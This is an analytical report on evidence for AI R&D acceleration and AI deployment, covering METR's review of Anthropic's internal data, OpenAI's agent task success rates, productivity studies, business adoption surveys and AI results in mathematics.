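Prices and public benchmark scores cover only the models that companies release. Laboratories also keep records of unreleased models, training compute and the work their researchers hand to AI agents. These records are the most direct evidence on AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which using AI speeds up AI development. Each company decides what outsiders see of its records, and it also sells the models they describe.

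Two sets of internal laboratory records came out in November 2026, and they seem to support opposite conclusions. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. OpenAI reported that its agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. The blogger thezvi quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and the amounts agents had spent on them. It also saw figures on training compute, headcount, code output, spending on agents, and algorithmic efficiency in pre-training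 and reinforcement learning. Its staff held about 15 interviews, which avoided particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant data in a few cases.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

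METR's overall judgement has a wider range, to allow for errors that a regression cannot detect. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Infobae reports two possible errors that would make the estimate too high: the index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Even at 1.3 times the earlier rate, Anthropic's progress on tasks of this kind would not have slowed.

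### A jump or a steeper trend

The estimate depends partly on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which the assessment calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended between July and October. Anthropic had published lower estimates, at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. METR attributes the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to the newer models in its data.

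According to thezvi, without the unreleased models one could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. A jump can look like an acceleration. For example, if a laboratory normally gains 15 points a year and one model adds an extra 13, that year's gain is 28 points, nearly 1.9 times the usual figure. Later models would show the difference, because progress returns to the old rate after a jump. The three unreleased models continued at the faster rate, but they were completed within about four months, which is a short test.

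Evidence from outside Anthropic shows a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. That is 1.17 times Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, a ratio below METR's interval for Anthropic.

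Part of the discrepancy comes from the baselines, since METR's starts in March 2024 and includes some months before that year's speed-up. In addition, Epoch AI scores released models, and a company that was behind can double its own rate of progress while the frontier moves at its usual pace. METR's result is therefore good evidence that Anthropic accelerated, but much weaker evidence that the whole industry did.

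### Compute, AI and other causes

METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up enough to explain the acceleration. Compute could still have contributed as much as in earlier years, because multiplying it by the same factor each year would have sustained the old rate of progress.

The model from the opening section shows how much the other factors would have to explain. If training compute had been growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute would have been growing 15-fold. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, with the same gain in scores per tenfold increase in effective compute, effective compute would have to grow 15^1.9, or about 170-fold, a year. If training compute still grew fivefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 34-fold a year.

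That would be an extraordinary change in methods, so part of the gain may have had other causes. Training on tasks similar to those in the index would raise AECI without an equal gain on other work, and so would letting models reason for longer. METR examined Anthropic's efficiency data and may know whether either contributed, but this is not publicly known.

METR estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, according to Infobae. If 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers also already had AI assistants in the baseline period, so the speed-up over having no AI at all would be somewhat larger.

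Developing models for a year without AI assistance would settle the cause, but nobody has run that experiment. METR instead ruled out faster compute growth and used interviews and surveys, which it found consistent with AI having doubled the pace. The conclusion at least contradicts what the investigators expected. According to thezvi, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

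### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its conclusions and state that they depended on redacted material. Readers can examine the benchmark trend but must largely trust the explanation of its cause.

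ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the reply of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He also said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

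A company preparing to sell shares has an interest in appearing to progress quickly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* offers some evidence that Anthropic is not exaggerating. METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies give it access to models.

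A later check may be less restricted. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received access broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. The six can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

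### OpenAI's records of delegated tasks

*Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes how OpenAI measured agents' success rate on the work its researchers give them. An AI classifier examines researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain and measures difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. Its trend chart omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

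The successes in the September data include tasks in which people intervened. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates for tasks that agents complete on their own, so the two sets of rates shouldn't be joined into one series.

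Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. This table, drawn from the two accounts of the November report, shows that the rates differed greatly by kind of work.

| Kind of work | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | ixbt |
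| Launching training runs | 35% | OpenAI |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | ixbt |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | OpenAI |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives agents' success rates for broader categories of tasks between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

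OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose they gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring at 79% and serving code at 25%. If monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the average would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents improved at neither. Such a shift could explain part of a 23-point rise. In September, however, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work. If they also chose harder tasks within each range of lengths, the published rise understates the improvement.

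Researchers also used far more inference compute. At list prices, the median researcher's agents used over $600 of compute a day in mid-August, about $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Running more attempts, or letting agents check their work for longer, can raise success rates without a better model. OpenAI's list prices probably exceed its own costs, so these figures are a better measure of growth in use than of the company's spending.

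### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam uses these records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He compares estimates of the 80% time horizon for the same models, and finds a 33-fold gap between ECI-based horizons and OpenAI's own, and a 41-fold gap for Google, based on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, he gives ratios of 111 and 114.

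The gap is wider when the comparison uses the best model from any company. Naam puts that model's extrapolated 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

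OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness s, so success rates at two task lengths are enough to fit it. Using the geometric midpoints of OpenAI's two task-length ranges, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the fit gives s = 1.0 for March and 0.66 for October.

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March | October | Growth | Implied doubling time |
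|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The curve has two parameters and is fitted to only two points, so the data can't test its shape, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. Still, the estimate of 16 minutes is close to the 12 implied by Naam's ratio. On this fit, he is right that the 80% horizon is low and has grown slowly. The 50% horizon, however, doubled about every five months, not much slower than the roughly four months on benchmarks. Agents got much better at long tasks that they had usually failed, while their reliability on short tasks hardly changed.

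Horizons on real work can be much shorter than on benchmarks and still grow as fast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, real work would stay about 20 months behind while its horizon grew eightfold each year. If the horizon on real work doubled only every 19 months, the gap would widen quickly. Which case describes research at OpenAI depends on the success rate a user needs.

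Critics have raised several objections, some of which Naam lists in an addendum. One is that some delegated tasks are impossible, for example because the experiment could never have worked. On a benchmark, someone has usually shown that a task can be done. If 20% of a researcher's requests were impossible, whatever the task length, even a perfect agent would only just reach an 80% success rate.

Impossible tasks could lower the measured horizon substantially, but not enough to explain the whole 33-fold difference. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, dividing October's success rates by 0.85 and fitting the curve again would give an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes on the remaining tasks, twice the earlier figure. If 40% were impossible, the horizon would be about 2.4 hours, nine times the earlier figure.

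Another difference is that METR's times are for people new to each project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may be for people who already know it. If so, that alone would make OpenAI's horizons look shorter. For a job that takes a newcomer two hours and an experienced colleague 20 minutes, the two times differ sixfold even though the agent is the same. Task mix adds to the difference, because researchers can finish easy jobs themselves and hand over those that are tedious or that they are stuck on.

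Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam says he has little Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. A lead could explain some of the gap for the best model from any company, but the factor of 33 comes from comparing matching models, so another company's lead would not reduce it. The remaining objection, that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, is stronger. A horizon of 26.7 hours exceeds the 16 hours at which METR had warned that its earlier measurements became unreliable.

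These objections cast more doubt on the exact ratios than on the practical conclusion that an OpenAI manager who wants to leave an agent to do research unsupervised should still expect frequent failures, whatever its time horizon on benchmarks.

### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR found for the company. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

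METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its earlier research on how poorly people estimate such effects.

Even accurate reports of a 12-fold gain would be compatible with twofold progress. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

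overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how much faster it became. If AI speeds up 55% of the work 12-fold, that part shrinks from 55 hours in every 100 to about 4.6. The other 45 hours remain, so the job takes just under 50 hours and the overall speed-up is 2.0. With a share of 25% the result would be 1.3, and with 73% it would be 3.0, so METR's whole range corresponds to plausible values of f.

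Under Amdahl's law, a doubling in reported productivity may do little to speed up overall progress. With f at 55%, raising the gain from sixfold to 12-fold increases the overall speed-up from 1.85 to 2.02, and an infinitely fast AI would increase it only to 2.2. Further acceleration would have to come mostly from AI taking on work that people still do, such as choosing experiments, or from shorter waits for training runs. The law does not confirm the 12-fold figure, however, because for any reported gain above twofold, some value of f gives twofold overall progress.

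OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute. The headcount answer implies that a team of 60 with agents is worth about as much as a team of 100 without them, a gain of 1.7-fold. The compute answer implies that 70 units of compute with agents are worth 100 without, a gain of 1.4-fold. The choice was hypothetical, but both figures are much closer to METR's estimate than to the Slack poll results.

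Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated a higher figure from code output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that, if each line of code was as useful as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

A standard economic formula illustrates the reasoning. Research output equals code^a × other work^(1 − a). If the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output when a is one third and raises it 2.8-fold when a is one half. The weak point is the assumption that the added code is as useful per line. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same function, useful code increases only fourfold, and output rises 1.6-fold when a is one third. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR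 disagree. Better models also depend on compute for experiments and training, not just researchers' output.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting better AI can speed it up further. In July 2026, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models whether this feedback could sustain itself. That depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find.

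In a simple model, each doubling of AI capability multiplies research effort by 2^a, but the next doubling takes 2^b times as much effort because researchers have used up the easier ideas. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. Suppose b is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If a is 0.7, the next two take 7.4 and 9.1 months, so progress slows even though AI helps throughout. If a is 1.3, they take 4.9 and 4.0 months, and progress keeps accelerating even if staff and compute don't grow.

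These cases cannot be distinguished from one measurement of acceleration, because AI can double the speed of research for a time even when b is larger than a. Estimating the two exponents would require measurements at several levels of capability, with the contributions of staff and compute removed. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it said it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

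The supply of ideas may be one such bottleneck. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports where OpenAI's researchers said the ideas behind two models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his or her own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety-monitoring researchers credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

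In terms of Amdahl's law, this suggests that the share of work that AI could speed up had begun to grow in one area. But the evidence is what a few employees recalled in interviews, where they also complained that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that needs close review.

Companies can also slow the feedback themselves, at least for particular models. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing resources assigned to Astra-class models in the RL work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%. Teams moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline, so total use hardly changed.

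## Surveys, usage data and field experiments on deployment

Outside AI laboratories, "deployment" can mean how many firms have access to AI, how often they use it, how deeply it is integrated into their work, or how much it changes what they produce. The figures fall steeply from the first measure to the last.

Two surveys of small American businesses show the drop. Goldman Sachs conducted one in August 2026 among 2,473 graduates of its training programme for business owners. The Tribune reported the results in *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), with further results in *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The other survey comes from PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*.

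| Share of all firms surveyed | Goldman Sachs | PYMNTS |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI, or have used it | 86% | 88% |
| Use it at least occasionally | – | 74% |
| Use it daily (Goldman Sachs) or frequently (PYMNTS) | 54% | 44% |
| Have fully integrated it into core operations | 15% | – |
| Report a positive financial effect | – | 44% |

The last row reports the owners' opinions, since none of them could observe the same business without AI. PYMNTS also found that 68% of frequent users had growing revenue, compared with 43% of occasional users, but this may be because growing firms have more money and more reason to try new tools.

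### The Census Bureau's changing question

The US Census Bureau's figures for small firms are about a quarter as high as Goldman Sachs's. In the six surveys to early October 2026, an average of 21–23% of firms with fewer than 20 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks. The Bureau's sample is nationally representative, whereas Goldman Sachs surveyed people who had sought out business training. The two-week window also excludes firms that tried AI once and stopped.

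The U.S. Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. On that question, according to the think tank EIG, use rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the new wording asks about "any business function". The first result with that wording was 17.3%. Because the question changed, the two-month rise from 10% to 17.3% does not measure growth in AI use alone.

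The old question had also produced an apparent slowdown. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart showing AI use among firms with at least 250 employees slipping from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. On the new question, use among these large firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The earlier dip did not begin a long decline, but because the wording changed, we cannot know how the old measure would have continued.

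Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the national series. Averaging six surveys at a time gives 17.9% for the winter, 20.2% for the spring and 23.3% for the late summer of 2026. Use grew by about 0.5 points a month between winter and spring and 0.85 between spring and late summer, so adoption sped up on this measure. On 19 October the Bureau changed the wording again, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI. The national rate was 24.6% before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% after it, with no obvious break so far.

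### Payments, weekly users and revenue

Payment records avoid the problem of wording. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cites an index from Ramp, a corporate card provider, showing that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The index is based on spending by Ramp's own customers, who may be quicker than average to buy new software. But it misses free tools and AI features inside other programs. In Goldman Sachs' survey, 73% of the owners who used AI either paid nothing or spent less than $100 a month.

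AI companies often announce how many people use their products each week. This figure comes closer to measuring how often people use AI, but someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who runs agents all day.

Revenue reflects the difference between light and heavy users. Reports usually give it as a run rate, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company's monthly revenue climbs steadily from $1 billion to $2 billion over a year, it ends with a run rate of $24 billion but has taken in only about $18 billion. For private companies, the figure also often comes from unnamed sources or from executives seeking investors. Even an accurate run rate measures only what customers pay for AI, which can differ greatly from what AI adds to their output.

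### METR's trials of developers

The best evidence on output comes from software development. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 developers work on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

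This was a small group of specialists using the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning group, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

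The trial probably missed much of the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks and submits the 70 on which AI saves 5% of the time, but holds back the 30 on which it would save 50%. The trial would measure a saving of 5%, while the average across all 100 tasks would be 18.5%.

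Becker and colleagues therefore think their estimate is probably a lower bound on the speed-up and only very weak evidence of its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, adjusts for the missing tasks and developers using assumptions that deliberately favour large effects, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. Agents also make it harder to measure how many hours a task took, because a developer may work on something else while an agent runs.

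A newer design lets all participants keep using AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result comes from a single, well-defined task where progress is easy to measure, so it may not apply to most development work. It is also not comparable with the 19% slowdown, because it measures the effect of using a newer model, while the slowdown measures the effect of having AI at all.

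### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues have reviewed and added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

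To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The doubling is well established, but how much of it came from AI remains uncertain.

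The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features rose along with the rest. Developers therefore do not seem to have met the target only on paper, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The extra code put a heavy load on reviewers. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% before the mandate to 68% by the end, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total had tripled, the number with such comments still grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. By this measure, careful human review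 grew only about a third as much as the number of pull requests, and the average pull request had also become larger.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not visibly suffer. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code would be to maintain, and they could not measure what the added features were worth to customers.

### From code to software that people use

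*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the losses through later stages of software development. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

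| Measure of output | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Files changed | 3.9-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3-fold |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, perhaps at the start of a busy project, so both figures may be too high. Demirer and colleagues looked for this bias by studying tools that do not use AI and by checking that adopters and the developers matched to them had followed the same trend before adoption. To explain the whole pattern, the bias would also have to raise commits far more than releases.

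They explain the losses with a production function in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, one stage would follow

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is the stage's output, A is what arrives from the AI-assisted stage and H is human effort, with all three starting at 1. If H stays at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%. Raising A tenfold adds 26%, and no further increase in A can add more than that. Doubling H as well doubles output. Faster code generation is therefore worth little to a company until it also expands or automates review, as the company in He's study did.

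Older code is a second obstacle. At that company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (code collections) created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer repositories also used more modern languages, so age may not be the only cause. Many established firms depend on old systems, so results from new projects may not carry over to them.

Demand is another limit. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use. Demand is less of a problem there because the company usually knows what it wants before anyone writes the code.

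Firms also have to invest in more than the tool. He and colleagues found that output rose by only about a tenth when a developer first used AI, and that most of the gain came with accumulated use. Their month-by-month estimates show a 1.5-fold effect after three months and a twofold effect after nine. Practice may not have caused all of this, because heavy users may have been becoming more productive anyway. The pattern does fit the history of computers, which raised productivity in the firms that also reorganised work and trained staff. In Goldman Sachs' survey, 77% of owners said more training and resources would help.

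### Slow institutions and fast spending

Narayanan and Kapoor expect losses and delays of this kind to hold AI back for decades. "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing methods, developing products and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that diffusion moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. They compare AI to electricity, which brought factory owners little benefit when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

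The Census figures partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT, three quarters of American firms did not report using AI in the previous two weeks. Health care fits the argument less well. One would expect safety rules to slow adoption there, but Kent Applied reports that use in health care and social assistance was 27.6% in early October, above the national average. However, the survey counts AI use in any business function, so it includes a clinic that uses AI only to write letters. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about decisions with serious consequences, which the survey does not measure separately.

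The main evidence against them is how fast spending has grown. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose 20-fold in nine months, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work, and code review had become largely automated within the same year. An organisation that wants to change can evidently do so much faster than the factories did.

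However, this company was close to an ideal case, with determined management and no limit on spending. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over those nine months, so AI spending per pull request rose about 12-fold. An AI company with customers like this would report very fast revenue growth, while its customers' output would grow far less. The spending could still be sensible, because $856 a month is about $10,000 a year, a small fraction of what most American software engineers earn, and a modest gain in output would cover it.

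Heavy use is also concentrated. Even at OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile used coding agents nearly ten times as much as the median researcher in October, measured at list prices. Revenue can therefore grow quickly while most firms change little. The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how widely AI has been adopted, but their timescale of decades looks too slow for software, where one company reorganised much of its work in under a year. No comparable study has followed a hospital or a law firm through the same change.

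### Why adoption is a poor gauge of capability

Adoption can rise without any improvement in the models, because firms buy licences, staff learn what the tools are good for and managers set targets. He and colleagues tried to separate these effects from those of better models but could not. As a check, they tested for the effect of a made-up model release in August 2025, when no new model came out. The made-up release appeared to raise output as much as the real ones.

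A company's models can also improve while their adoption stays flat. The share of Ramp's customers that pay OpenAI has levelled off since late 2025, although GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points above GPT-5 on the ECI. Many businesses had chosen Anthropic, which by October had more paying customers in Ramp's index than any other provider. The plateau reflected competition between suppliers, which data on OpenAI's customers alone would not have shown.

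Surveys that ask whether a firm uses AI don't measure improvement among existing users. In METR's pilot, switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 cut the time needed to reach a given result by almost half, but users of either model would have answered "yes" to the Census Bureau's question.

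## AI in scientific discovery: case reports and studies of science

Most evidence on AI's contribution to science consists of single results that a company or researcher chose to announce. Few of these announcements include the number of failed attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

AI's role differs from case to case. AlphaFold, which DeepMind published in 2021, is a specialised instrument that predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had posed that problem decades earlier. DeepMind tested the system in a blind contest, on structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) class it as a strong aid to designing things for scientists to test. LLMs more often act as assistants that search the literature or write code for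 researchers. In 2026, companies began to present them as the source of important results, mainly in mathematics.

People can easily mistake an AI model's literature search for a discovery. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions already in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

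### FrontierMath Erdős

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that most evidence of AI solving research problems had not come from controlled conditions. He said companies announced successes but not failures, and rarely disclosed the cost or how much mathematicians had helped. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark built to meet these objections. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he found most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The chosen problems yielded 68 conjectures.

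The benchmark uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computation and 72 hours, and works without human guidance or internet access. A separate program then checks that the model has proved exactly the stated conjecture without adding assumptions.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. The 95% interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%. Astra probably didn't solve those two by luck, because it solved both in every further attempt. Epoch AI ran those attempts with larger budgets and other settings, so they don't count towards the score.

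| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The budget affects the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the main run at an older model's prices and accidentally let Astra spend nearly twice the limit. Astra disproved problem 1 in that run for $405, but Epoch AI later excluded the result. At the limit, a solution cost roughly $10,000 on average, including failed attempts. Across all attempts, the average was about $44,000 per solved conjecture, partly because Epoch AI kept trying conjectures that Astra never solved, completing 172 attempts at 56 of them.

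The requirement to use Lean probably makes models look weaker at mathematics than they are. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit-distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it includes a derivation of a deep result that Lean's standard library lacked.

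People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. Before the benchmark existed, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Together, these figures are strong evidence that AI's output in this field sped up in 2026. It is unknown how much of the increase came from better models and how much from spending more on each problem, because OpenAI did not work within a published budget.

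### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they cover 372 problems. According to OpenAI, the model failed on thousands of others, which the company has not published, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. If there were at least 2,000 failures, the success rate was at most 16%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the problems were. Several mathematicians found some questions so specific that they suspected the model had posed them itself, and OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

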